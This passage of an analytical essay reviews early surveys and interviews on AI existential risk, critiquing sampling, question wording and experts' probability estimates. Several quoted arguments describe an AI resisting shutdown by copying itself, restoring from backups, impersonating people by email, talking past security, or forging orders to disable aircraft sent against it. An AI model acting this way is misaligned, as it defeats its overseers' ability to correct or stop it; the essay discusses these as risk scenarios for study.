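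Twenty-nine of the 100 most cited researchers answered, with a mean of 8%. If the other 71 had all answered zero, the mean for all 100 would have been 2.3%. If they had all given the AGI group's 24%, it would have been about 19%. Any estimate within this wide range depends on assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

Müller and Bostrom checked whether non-respondents expected AI later than respondents did. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy group and 17 from the most cited researchers, and urged them by personal email to respond, which three did. The two highly cited researchers expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's mean and median, and the philosopher expected it earlier than the mean but later than the median. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three people were too few for a confident judgement, but said they had found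 no evidence that non-respondents expected AI later. The check was worth making, but it is weak evidence. People who respond to a second round of emails probably differ from people who refuse to take part, such as Dreyfus. The published comparison also covers only dates, so it does not show whether the three were more or less afraid of a catastrophe.

An older poll suggests that the choice of audience made a large difference. At AI@50, a 2006 conference to mark the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people were asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and answered. Of these, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 4% of respondents said that high-level machine intelligence would never reach a 50% probability. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than doing most jobs, so the wording explains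 some of the contrast. But many AI@50 attendees would probably have found a question about existential catastrophe as pointless as Dreyfus did.

Recent research has shown how strongly self-selection can affect survey answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a poll at Harvard University that used a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. Small changes in wording and more than two years of progress in AI may have contributed to the difference, but the audience had also chosen to attend.

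### The wording and order of the questions

Müller and Bostrom tried to keep their questionnaire neutral. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" because they thought that words such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" would link the questionnaire to particular groups and put others off. Their invitation to the most cited researchers partly undermined this effort. At the end of the email, they wrote that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so anyone who read that far knew that one of the organisers was writing about the dangers of superintelligence.

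They also chose the order of the questions deliberately. They first asked which research approaches would contribute most, so that respondents would think about what building such a machine would involve before guessing a date. They then asked about the date, the chance of greatly superhuman machines, and finally the impact on humanity. By the last question, respondents had spent several minutes imagining successful AI research and had just considered machines that outperform everyone, which may have made an extreme outcome seem more likely. Nobody can measure this effect, because all respondents saw the questions in the same order.

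The order of the questions also made the last one ambiguous. It asked about the impact of high-level machine intelligence, which need only match a typical human, but Müller and Bostrom reported the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence". Some respondents probably had in mind the superhuman machines from the previous question, while others kept to the definition they had read at the start. An anonymous respondent pointed out that a bundle of narrow programs, such as a medical version of Watson and another for legal work, might meet that definition without having general intelligence, though it is hard to see how such a bundle could take over the world.

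Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist, objected that the questionnaire made sense only for people who believed that high-level machine intelligence was possible. He thought that forcing non-believers to assume its existence would make their answers very hard to interpret. This is a serious problem for a minority of the replies, since nearly 18% of respondents ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to achieving such intelligence. A respondent asked for the probability of a catastrophe caused by something he considers impossible might enter zero, spread his answers evenly, or imagine a science-fiction world and answer for that.

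Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on machines that learn by trial and error, complained that the question about impact lacked a baseline for comparison. A world with advanced AI might be bad by today's standards but better than the same world without it. He also objected to a single "impact on humanity", because people disagree about what is good. He concluded that the questions "invite us not to think carefully". A five-box form does encourage quick answers, and it records people's reasons only if they volunteer them. The blogger Alexander Kruel's email interviews from the same period gave researchers more room to explain.

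### The record of expert prediction

Even a perfect sample of AI researchers would be of limited use if they were bad at predicting AI. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. The predicted dates were often more than fifty years apart. About a third fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of the year it was made. Fifteen of the dates had already passed without human-level AI, and those failed predictions closely resembled the others.

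Armstrong and Sotala had expected this from psychological research on expertise. Experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback and at problems they can break into parts, but badly at unique problems without feedback. Nobody who predicts human-level AI gets any feedback until it arrives. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between "grind" and "insight". A manager can estimate how long a large amount of ordinary work will take, but it is much harder to predict when somebody will have a new idea, such as one that would settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. If human-level AI needed new ideas, predicting it was even harder than predicting such a solution, because forecasters did not know what the ideas had to achieve.

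Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) that they had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person who made it was an expert. As a result, several people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

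Armstrong also sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them. Of the AGI researchers' predictions, 54% were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% were for more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers, the figures were 27% and 23%. The data are sparse, but they suggest that AGI researchers were considerably more optimistic about timing than the rest of the field, as AI Impacts suspected of the attendees at AGI-09.

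The correction doesn't change the wide disagreement or the lack of feedback, and both are more serious problems for forecasts of catastrophe. A researcher who predicts AI within 20 years can find out that she was wrong, but one who gives an 8% chance of existential catastrophe will learn nothing about the quality of that estimate if AI never arrives, and very little if it arrives and all goes well. Armstrong and Sotala also argued that when many experts with the same training reach opposite conclusions, the conclusions can't come from the training. The answers at AGI-09 fit that description. However, a poor record of predicting dates doesn't show that the risk estimates were too high, since they could just as easily have been too low.

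Müller and Bostrom cited this work and replied that their aim was to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions. They also made a more modest argument for studying the risks, which did not depend on a survey. They knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop or that superintelligent machines would be good for humanity. Grace, who has led four later surveys of AI researchers, makes a similar defence in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says that people often assumed nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and that even unreliable guesses are enough to show this is false. She adds that governments have to act on some view of the future, and she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

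In Grace's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median probability of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used this result as the human benchmark in November 2026. In the same month, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

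## Email interviews with AI researchers

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong reader who posted as XiXiDu, began emailing scientists to ask how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He published their replies, including their reasons, which most surveys of the period left out. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, he interviewed 37 experts, and most seem to have found extinction implausible. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an exception, putting the risk at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

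AI Impacts thought the series probably ended in 2012, but *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates it from 2011 to 2013. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong.

### Whom Kruel asked

Kruel said he had no well-defined method for choosing people. He wrote to researchers with many citations or a good reputation, people with Wikipedia entries, authors he found by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning", and anyone other people suggested. A research associate of the Singularity Institute was not very afraid of the first researchers Kruel had interviewed, but he was afraid of Legg and of Abram Demski, a doctoral student who wrote "brilliant comments" on LessWrong but still took paid work on a self-improving AI. He suggested both, and Kruel interviewed them.

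LessWrong's list of interviewees also includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier, so not everyone on it was an AI researcher. AI Impacts classified the 27 people whose predictions were detailed enough for a dataset on timing. Ten were AGI researchers, 13 did other work in AI, one was a futurist, and three were none of these.

In his email, Kruel addressed each person as a "noted expert" and explained that he was conducting an informal interview for a community blog. He also named the people he had already interviewed, so recipients could read the earlier answers before writing their own. Some did, so the answers were not fully independent. Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist at Sandia National Laboratories, said he had been enjoying the earlier answers, and the computer scientist Peter Bentley wrote that he agreed with Pat Hayes, whose interview had already appeared.

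### How the extinction question changed

Kruel put the main question in at least five ways:

- He asked Jürgen Schmidhuber, a leading researcher on neural networks, for the probability of "us being wiped out by badly done AI".
- He asked Legg about "negative" consequences, which he defined as human extinction, and "extremely negative" ones, which he defined as human suffering.
- He asked Hayes, Nilsson and several others about human extinction as a result of badly done AI.
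- He then dropped the words "badly done" and asked about AI that could modify itself and was not provably safe.
- Finally, he added the words "within 100 years".

Schmidhuber's answer in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, "Low for the next few months," shows why the question needed a time frame. Kruel added the 100-year limit after Kevin Korb, who taught machine learning at Monash University, objected that humanity is certain to die out sooner or later. Korb was right that a limit was needed, although humanity's eventual extinction would not necessarily be caused by AI.

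Kruel said on LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI* that he had twice asked LessWrong readers to help refine his questions and had changed them both times. He defended them as "both neutral and to the point". XiXiDu's *Interview Series On Risks From AI* at one time described the series as "unreflective, poorly thought-out". The changes probably improved the questions, but two people may have given their figures in response to different versions.

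### What "badly done" meant

Kruel wrote the question out as a conditional probability:

P(human extinction | badly done AI)

In a note, he defined "badly done" AI as an AGI capable of modifying itself that is "not provably non-dangerous". This definition is odd because it includes an AI built with every reasonable precaution but no proof of safety, even if the AI never harmed anyone.

An answer could depend heavily on whether the respondent used Kruel's definition of "badly done" or the ordinary meaning of the words. Suppose that one in ten self-modifying AIs without a safety proof goes seriously wrong, and that half of those failures kill everyone. The answer is then 5% under Kruel's definition, but 50% if "badly done" means that the AI has already gone wrong.

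Several interviewees also thought such a proof was impossible. Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, asked what would have happened if the Wright brothers had needed to prove aeroplanes safe before building one. Leo Pape, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, replied that proof is for mathematics, not for actual machines. If they were right, every self-modifying AGI would count as badly done, so the condition would not exclude any of them. Demski complained that describing an AI as badly done "pushes around the probability", because a badly done AI should by definition have some bad consequences. He added that the definition, read literally, already covered some existing programs, which had done little harm.

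Not everyone answered the conditional question. Nilsson gave a probability for "the current century", which seems to be an estimate of the overall risk. But Michael Littman, who worked on machines that learn by trial and error, stated the condition before giving his answer.

### The answers

| Respondent | Answer on human extinction | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pat Hayes | "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." | Badly done AI, no deadline |
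| Monica Anderson | 0.00% | Self-modifying AI; published with the 100-year limit |
| Michael Littman | "epsilon", meaning a negligible amount | Badly done AI, no deadline |
| Paul Cohen | "near zero" | Self-modifying AI, no deadline |
| Nils Nilsson | 0.01% | This century |
| Tim Finin | 0.001, or 0.1% | Badly done AI, no deadline |
| Abram Demski | 0.001, or 0.1% | Badly done AI of roughly human level, no deadline |
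| Brandon Rohrer | Under 1% | Badly done AI, no deadline |
| Peter Gacs | Near 1% | Self-modifying AI; published with the 100-year limit |
| Shane Legg | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Within about a year of human-level AI |
| Donald Loveland | "Ultimately 95%" | No deadline; includes gradual replacement by artificial life |
| Michael Dyer | No figure for extinction; 100% for loss of human dominance | No deadline given |
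| Pei Wang | Rejected the use of a probability | Self-modifying AI, no deadline |

Most of these figures are far below the 8% average that the most cited researchers gave Müller and Bostrom for an existential catastrophe. That category is broader than extinction, but the form of the question may also have affected the answers. Müller and Bostrom gave people five boxes, and people may have put something in each. Someone who thinks a danger is far-fetched and is given only a blank space will probably write zero or a very small number. Rohrer described his own answers as "wild-ass guesses".

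Wang thought it made little sense to talk about the probability of human extinction from AI unless one dropped the mathematical meaning of "probability". He wrote that AI could lead to extinction, as could other major scientific results, but that this was no reason to stop research. It would therefore be a mistake to count his refusal to give a probability as a low estimate.

### Reasons for low estimates

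Hayes thought a superintelligent machine would want nothing, and pictured it as an unworldly boffin who thinks about whatever people ask and has no ambition to change the world. William Uther, another AI researcher, said that most of his colleagues were working on intelligence and "not artificial self-motivation". He expected problems with AI to be less like the film *The Terminator* than like the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until it floods the house. He found this less worrying because the AI would not be trying to hurt anyone.

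A LessWrong reader replied that Uther had drawn the wrong lesson from a well-chosen story. In Bostrom's example of the solar system turned into a computer, the machine is also just trying to solve the problem that people gave it. Hayes also argued that his boffin would have no means of making far-reaching changes. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether people would let a very capable AI act on the world. Laurent Orseau, an AGI researcher, thought that the safest system would only answer questions, but that it could not learn by itself and might never become as clever as people wanted. If so, developers would have a strong reason to build the more dangerous kind.

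Other interviewees expected people to switch off an AI that misbehaved. Uther thought that an off switch would usually be enough, and that everyone else would quickly destroy a machine that set out to kill humanity. Anderson, a programmer who had founded a company to develop AI that understands language, argued that ten people with pitchforks and ten copies of last year's best AI could always unplug the latest model, which assumes that the older AIs would side with the humans. Orseau, however, thought an AGI might be very hard to destroy even if it were no more intelligent than a human, because it could copy itself, restore itself from backups, send emails in other people's names and talk its way past security.

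Some of the sceptics did not believe in rapid self-improvement. Littman thought that a machine could not become much more intelligent by introspection, because it would have to try things out in the real world. Uther asked why research laboratories, which are surely cleverer than any one member, had not already set off an intelligence explosion by designing ever cleverer laboratories. Orseau suspected that if the brain's software were easy to improve, natural selection would have improved it.

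Some researchers expected fast improvement but saw little danger. Cohen, a professor at the University of Arizona, was "quite sure" that a machine able to understand what it read would become vastly more productive than humans within days, weeks or months. Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, thought rapid self-improvement was nearly certain if the AI was well designed, and called safety "essential, but not a difficult task at all". He argued that AIs designed with unstable motives would never become generally intelligent enough to be dangerous. His confidence about safety depends on this claim. If it is wrong, the rapid improvement he predicted could be dangerous.

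Hector Levesque, who worked on how computers represent knowledge, gave a weaker argument. He thought other causes of extinction were so much more likely that surviving AI would be comparatively easy if humanity survived them all. This doesn't follow, since avoiding a pandemic doesn't make a machine's goals any safer. Cohen similarly pointed to wars over water and land, and David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, to nuclear and biological weapons. Such comparisons may help people decide where to spend money first, but they are little help in predicting what AI would do once it existed.

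Plaisted also expected people to be so worried about the misuse of intelligent computers that they would take precautions. Yet he said that he was not worried himself because the problems of AI were so hard, and that awareness of the risks was probably lower than it should be. His low estimate therefore depended on people becoming more worried than they were.

Peter Gacs, who studied the theory of computation, gave a different reason for his 1% estimate. He thought machines might make humans irrelevant, but that humans would then not be worth exterminating and at least some would survive for centuries. He acknowledged that species die out every day without anyone intending it. J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book about giving AI a conscience, found extinction "unlikely but not inconceivable" and expected it only if a military built AI into a doomsday device and another military called its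 bluff.

### Nilsson's combination of answers

Nilsson gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100, defining it as machines that could do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. He put the chance that such an AI would then improve itself to a superhuman level at 5% within hours, 50% within days and 90% within five years. But he put the chance of human extinction this century at only 0.01%.

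Ignoring machines that arrive in the last few years of the century, his answers imply about an 81% chance of superhuman AI by 2100:

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

If only superhuman AI could cause extinction, the risk once it existed would be 0.0001/0.81, or about 1 in 8,000. Nilsson's estimates are consistent only if he was almost certain that such machines would be harmless, weak or under control, and he did not explain why. LessWrong readers suggested that doing 80% of jobs might require much less than general intelligence, or that Nilsson did not think intelligence alone would make a machine powerful. He also used his employment test to define "superhuman", so he may have been thinking of an excellent worker rather than a machine as far above humans as humans are above mice.

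He may also have expected safety research to succeed. He called the goals of LessWrong "extremely important" and wanted slightly more spending on safe AI at first, then "vastly" more as AGI approached. If so, his 0.01% estimate assumed that people would take the danger seriously. He warned that his answers might be hasty, so it would be unwise to read too much into the exact figure.

### Extinction by replacement

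Dyer, who studied how computers could understand language, put the probability that humans would lose their dominant position at 100%. He argued that any civilisation that avoids destroying itself will eventually make artificial versions of its own intelligence, partly because biological creatures are badly suited to long space voyages. He thought humans would then avoid extinction only if "our robot masters" chose to keep some of them. Dyer did not say how likely they were to do so, so his 100% is not an estimate of extinction risk.

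Loveland, a retired professor who had worked on automated theorem proving, gave a figure of 95%. It covered a natural progression in which humans evolve into artificial life or give way to it, and he hoped that humanity would survive long enough for this to happen. He also felt that humans were safe from an AI takeover this century. His figure is compatible with a very low risk by 2100, and quoting it without his explanation would make him seem more worried than anyone else in the series.

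Carrier's answers depended even more on definitions. If anyone built AGI, he put the chance that people would voluntarily replace *Homo sapiens* with a machine-based successor at over 90%, but he did not expect a 50% chance of this before the year 3000. If an AI were powerful enough to stop people taking its power away, he put the chance of involuntary extinction between 33% and 67%. He thought the probability of such an AI was less than 10⁻²⁰.

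Carrier argued that AI depends on power stations and computers that people can shut down or bomb, and that by the time it had its own, humans would be merging with machines. This is a reason to think a takeover is unlikely, but it can't justify an estimate with twenty zeros. Someone entitled to that much confidence could make a similar claim every second for the age of the universe and probably never be wrong. Carrier still supported the Singularity Institute's work and wanted a safety expert on every AGI team.

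### Shane Legg's "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%"

Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He told Kruel that humanity would probably die out eventually and that technology would probably play a part, but that extinction within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. For the one-year period, he wrote "I don't know," gave the two figures, and added that he thought nobody had a good estimate.

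Legg mentioned both 5% and 50% to describe his uncertainty, so it would be wrong to quote either number alone as his estimate. He gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2050. If all such AI counts as "badly done", his answers imply an overall risk of between 4.5% and 45% by about 2051. Even the lower figure is 450 times Nilsson's estimate for the whole century. Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second.

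He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently. He wanted much more money for safety, but thought the main obstacle was cultural, since few researchers expected to see human-level AI in their lifetimes. He also feared that if the mainstream began to worry only late, governments and companies might secretly panic and start an arms race. He saw a "chicken and egg" problem in trying to make AGI safe before anyone knew how it would work.

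Legg's position later gave his opinion more weight. TIME reported in 2023 that he had led DeepMind's technical safety team for AGI and liked to raise the risks with job applicants to see how they reacted. At the time, he gave a 70% chance that researchers would have worked out how to make powerful AI behave as intended by 2028. The remaining 30% is the chance of missing that date, so it is not an updated estimate of extinction risk.

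### Demski's calculation

Demski was unusual in showing how he reached his estimate. He described one scenario in which a human-level AI would be very likely to wipe out humanity and gave a rough probability for each of its five conditions.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| The AI has or forms long-term goals of its own | 0.1 |
| Nobody has socialised it, for example by discouraging antisocial behaviour | 0.1 |
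| It works out how to use spare computing power on the internet | 0.9 |
| It has a goal that implies human extinction | 0.5 |
| It has no peers of similar ability | 0.1 |

Multiplying them gives:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00045

This is 0.045%, or about 1 in 2,200. Demski rounded it up to 0.001 (0.1%) to allow for other ways in which AI might cause extinction. More than half of his final figure comes from scenarios he did not describe, although he considered the one he described the most plausible.

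The first published version of the interview included an extra factor of 0.1 in the calculation. The result was 0.000045, which Demski rounded up to 0.0001. A reader pointed out the error in the comments, and the risk in the corrected interview is ten times as high. The error was easy to miss because people have no intuition for whether 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 is more reasonable here.

The answer is also very sensitive to the three factors of 0.1. Raising each to 0.5 would raise the product to about 5.6%, or 125 times as much. Demski chose the low values because he thought social pressure could correct many designs, and because software is easy to copy, so a human-level AI would soon be joined by others. But the factors affect one another. Demski pointed out that if many similar AIs exist, what matters is whether most of them have a terrible goal, rather than whether one does. He also thought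 that access to more computers would make an AI more dangerous. Multiplying the factors is correct only if each is the probability *given* the ones before it, and he did not say whether he had estimated them that way.

He worried mainly about his own reasoning. He had listed factors that might reduce the risk and multiplied them together, so each added factor could only lower the estimate. He asked whether this reflected the real situation, or whether he had found so many reassuring factors because he had looked for them. The result was much lower than his earlier estimates, even though he had tried harder then to refute the idea that AI was dangerous.

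Demski had a personal reason to want a low estimate. A few years earlier, Yudkowsky had asked him by phone whether he would publish the correct logic for an AI if he discovered it. Demski said yes, and Yudkowsky would not work with him because he thought the risk was too great. Demski then wrote a blog post to convince himself that he had been rational. His figures "just barely" supported continuing his research, and only until a cut-off date. Few other interviewees said anything similar about their motives, but many of them also earned their living from AI.

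### Refusals and missing answers

In an early roundup that accompanied Schmidhuber's interview, Kruel wrote that most of the experts he had contacted had not replied. A few answered but asked him not to publish what they said, and he paraphrased some of these replies anonymously. One expert thought the Singularity Institute's people were intelligent but naive about the nature of thinking. Another took the risks seriously and believed an AI could in principle take over the world, but thought humanity was much more likely to destroy itself by other means first.

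Kruel published his first group of interviews with eleven further replies from people who declined to answer or did not want their answers made public. A roboticist avoided speculation because he was "not a futurist". One person's employer did not allow such interviews, and another person thought the subject best left to science-fiction writers. A third supported asking experts for probabilities but said he knew too little to give any himself, though he might be more forthcoming "in private in a bar". Some of those who refused thought the danger was absurd, but others may have been reluctant to admit in public that they were worried, so there is no simple way to correct for the refusals.

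One LessWrong reader also objected that all the researchers in Nilsson's group except Nilsson seemed unfamiliar with the work of Steve Omohundro, who had argued that AIs with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. The reader thought answers from people who did not know this argument were not very informative. Kruel, who found the argument unconvincing, doubted that reading it would change the researchers' opinions. Nilsson had sent Kruel one of Omohundro's articles and still put the risk at 0.01%, so unfamiliarity with the argument cannot explain every low answer.

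When someone suggested that taxi drivers might predict AI better than experts, another reader replied that the interviews were a survey of attitudes and that nobody should use them to find out whether AI was dangerous. Littman, who had questioned his colleagues at Princeton in a similar way in 2001, agreed that such exercises were limited and thought the answers revealed more about "the mental state of researchers" than about the future. The interviews are good evidence that established researchers who dismissed the danger had several incompatible reasons, but poor evidence of how common each view was.

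Some people still used the series to reassure the public. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute, wrote in a notice titled *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI* that the interview with John Laird and Kristinn Thórisson had "helped dispel some concerns and misconceptions about AI". Two researchers' opinions can show that not everyone in the field is worried, but dispelling the concerns requires answering the arguments behind them.

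### The predicted dates and AI in 2026

Kruel also asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, assuming that no catastrophe halted progress. Twenty people gave all three dates. The medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070, according to AI Impacts, which combined answers to slightly different versions of the question. In the later version, the AI had to match or beat people in science, mathematics, engineering and programming, though it could be stronger in some than in others.

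By December 2026, AI had solved several famous open problems in mathematics and was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. In mathematics and programming, it had met Kruel's standard about nine years before the median 50% date. Science and engineering are harder to judge. Hall had told Kruel that much scientific work is experiments and data gathering, which depend more on resources than on intelligence, and AI that excels at proofs may still have to wait for laboratory work. Progress has been closer to the median 10% date than to the 50% one. The forecasts allowed a 10% chance of progress this fast, so it doesn't make them bad forecasts.

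The medians leave out people who would not give dates, some of whom expected much slower progress. John Tromp, who studied algorithms and the game of Go, believed that computers would master only well-defined, specialised tasks in his lifetime, and refused to guess beyond about 40 years. Among those who gave dates, the 50% estimates ranged from Loosemore's 2020 to Korb's 2200.

Anderson gave AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, and Legg gave it the same chance by 2028. Both forecasts now look far-sighted, but Anderson put the risk of extinction at 0.00% and Legg thought it might be as high as 50%, so being right about the dates doesn't show who was right about extinction. Littman had expected AI much later, with a 50% chance by 2062, but faster progress did not alarm him. In Amii's *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), he maintained that people, not programs, were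 in charge.

Humanity's survival so far is also weak evidence about the accuracy of these estimates. Kruel's final question covered a hundred years, and most earlier versions had no deadline. Legg's answer covered only about a year from human-level AI, but people disagree about when that year should begin. Even if everyone agreed that it had passed safely, this would favour his 5% estimate over his 50% estimate by only 0.95 to 0.5, or slightly less than two to one.

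## Polls of LessWrong readers

LessWrong readers, who saw most of Kruel's interviews on the forum, also gave their own views in polls. The blogger Scott Alexander, who posted there as Yvain and later wrote Astral Codex Ten, surveyed them in 2009 and every year from 2011 to 2014. In every year for which he reported a ranking, they named a bioengineered pandemic as the greatest danger. People often assume they chose AI, because Yudkowsky founded the site and wrote most of its early essays.

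| Year | Respondents | Chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that kills over 90% of people: mean (median) | Danger named most often | Share naming unfriendly AI | AI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 73.1% (80%) | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 67.6% (80%) | Bioengineered pandemic, 17.8% | 16.5% | 2nd |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 71.1% (80%) | Bioengineered pandemic, 23% | 13.5% | 3rd |
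| 2013 | 1,636 | 72.9% (80%) | Bioengineered pandemic, 22.8% | 14.2% | 3rd |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 72.1% (80%) | Bioengineered pandemic, 20.6% | 16.2% | 2nd |

The 2009 row has gaps because Alexander could not work out how to analyse the answers to some questions, so he left those questions out of *Survey Results*, his post on that year's poll.

The common belief that AI came first in these polls was nearly true in 2011. According to *2011 Survey Results*, the bioengineered pandemic got 194 votes and unfriendly AI got 180. The gap grew to 112 votes in 2012 and 141 in 2013, then fell to 66 in 2014.

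AI's moves between second and third place mean little because the margins were small. In 2012 it finished 11 votes behind environmental collapse and five ahead of nuclear war, and in 2014 it was again five votes ahead of nuclear war. Pandemics had a larger lead than the table shows, because natural pandemics were a separate option and received about another 8% of the votes each year. A single option for all pandemics would have received between 26% and 32%.

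### What a vote for AI meant

Alexander asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Each person chose one, so a vote shows which danger someone ranked first but not how likely they thought it was. If a hundred readers all put the risk from a pandemic at 11% and the risk from AI at 9%, AI would get no votes, even though every reader thought the danger was substantial.

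Multiplying AI's share of the votes by the total risk therefore does not give the risk from AI. For 2014 the result would be 16.2% of 27.9%, or about 4.5%. Its closeness to the 5% median for extinction by AI that Sandberg and Bostrom reported in 2008 is a coincidence.

A vote showed which disaster a respondent thought most likely, but not how likely they thought it was. Each year, about 4% of respondents chose an asteroid strike. The estimate Bostrom cited puts the chance of a large impact at about 0.02% per century. Anyone who accepted that figure and still voted for asteroids must have thought every other disaster even less likely, yet their vote counted as much as that of someone who thought AI would probably kill everyone.

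AI probably got fewer votes because of the deadline. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2150 could consider it the worst danger humanity would ever face and still vote for a pandemic. In 2011 readers' median date for the singularity was 2080, and a quarter of those who answered chose 2150 or later. These dates leave out many of the sceptics, because Alexander had told people to leave the question blank if they did not expect a singularity. One reader had entered 2350 while thinking a singularity less than 50% likely.

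Some readers suspected that mentioning 2100 in the catastrophe question had biased people's estimates of the singularity date towards that year. Alexander changed the order of the questions after the first 104 responses and found no significant difference between the answers before and after the change.

One reader pointed out that the threshold of 90% dead also excluded disasters that would kill few people but permanently limit humanity's future. AI might have ranked higher on a question about extinction, as it did in the Oxford survey.

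The options could also overlap. In 2013 a reader asked why anybody would choose AI over nanotechnology or biotechnology, since malicious people could use less advanced AI to develop both kinds of weapons before anyone built a superintelligence. An engineered disease would then cause the deaths, even if nobody could have made it without AI.

Another reader replied that runaway nanomachines would be fairly easy to stop, because they would run only on the fuel their designers had chosen and an air force could burn them. An unfriendly AI, the reader argued, would have foreseen the bombers and sent forged orders to take the planes apart for maintenance. This is a good reason to think that AI would be harder to stop than a nanotechnology accident, but it does not show that AI was likely to arrive first.

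### The chance of reaching 2100

In all five surveys, the median respondent gave humanity an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that kills 90% of people. The implied risk of 20% is close to the Oxford median of 19%, but the Oxford figure was for extinction. Since some disasters that kill 90% of people would leave survivors, LessWrong readers were probably a little less pessimistic than the people at the conference. The means are lower than the medians because a minority were very worried. In 2014, a quarter put the chance at 55% or less.

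The fall in the mean from 73.1% in 2009 to 67.6% in 2011 is weak evidence that readers had become more afraid. Some people in 2011 typed their probabilities as decimals, and Alexander could not tell whether ".01" meant 1% or 0.01%. If one person in twenty typed 0.8 to mean 80% and it was counted as 0.8%, the mean would drop by about four percentage points.

The misleading label on the 2013 and 2014 results is a more serious problem. The figures, about 72% and 73%, appear under "P(Global catastrophic risk)", which suggests that readers thought a catastrophe was very likely. They are almost certainly the chance of *avoiding* one, because they barely differ from the 2012 figure, which was labeled "No catastrophic risk".

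The label seems to have confused the organisers too. In *2014 Survey Results* they remarked that, "weirdly", people who believed in catastrophic risk were less likely to agree with ideas from Yudkowsky's essays or with MIRI's mission. If a high number means survival, the result means that supporters of MIRI's mission were more pessimistic about the century, which is unsurprising. The correlation was weak, at −0.17, so agreement with the mission accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the answers.

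Alexander also tested how well respondents judged their own certainty, which hardly any other early survey did. In 2011 he asked what year Newton published the *Principia*. People were 34% confident on average, and 42% were close enough to count as correct. Respondents did much worse in 2012, when only 17% of those who were about 50% sure of Thomas Bayes's birth year were right.

The 2013 survey ended with a game, and 647 people gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the share of respondents who cooperated in it. Only 53.5% of the ranges contained the true share. Trivia and games are a poor guide to how well someone can forecast events over a century, but these results are a reason to distrust the respondents' confidence in general.

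### Involvement in the community

Many respondents were only loosely involved with LessWrong. In 2011, 89 people had never looked at the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, while 253 had read almost all of them. In 2012, nearly half of respondents had never posted or commented. Only about 4% of 2011 respondents worked in AI.

One reader used the 2011 data to test whether more committed members held different views. The analysis covered the 822 people who answered at least one probability question and used percentages instead of decimals. The reader measured involvement by combining time in the community, how much of the Sequences a person had read, and karma, the points that members award to each other's posts and comments. More involved members were more likely to name unfriendly AI, gave humanity a lower chance of reaching 2100, and expected the singularity sooner.

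These differences were probably not due to chance. The reader made about two dozen comparisons and counted a difference only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. If there were no real differences, that many comparisons would produce about 0.25 false positives on average. But the reader did not report how much more likely committed members were to name AI.

In 2011, 180 respondents chose AI as the disaster most likely to kill nearly everyone by 2100, and 420 had read about three-quarters or more of Yudkowsky's Sequences. Even if all 180 votes for AI came from those 420 readers, at most 43% of them chose AI. Most of them therefore chose another disaster or did not choose one.

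Committed members may have worried more about AI because they were better informed. The Sequences explain at length why a powerful machine need not share human values, and someone who had not read them might have known of the danger only from films. If the arguments are sound, knowing them should make people more worried.

Group influence would produce the same pattern. Newcomers may adopt the opinions of writers they admire, members may reward agreement with karma, and people who find the fear of AI silly may leave. People who already feared AI may also have been more likely to join and to read the essays. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these causes. Someone would have to follow the same readers for several years to find out who changed their mind.

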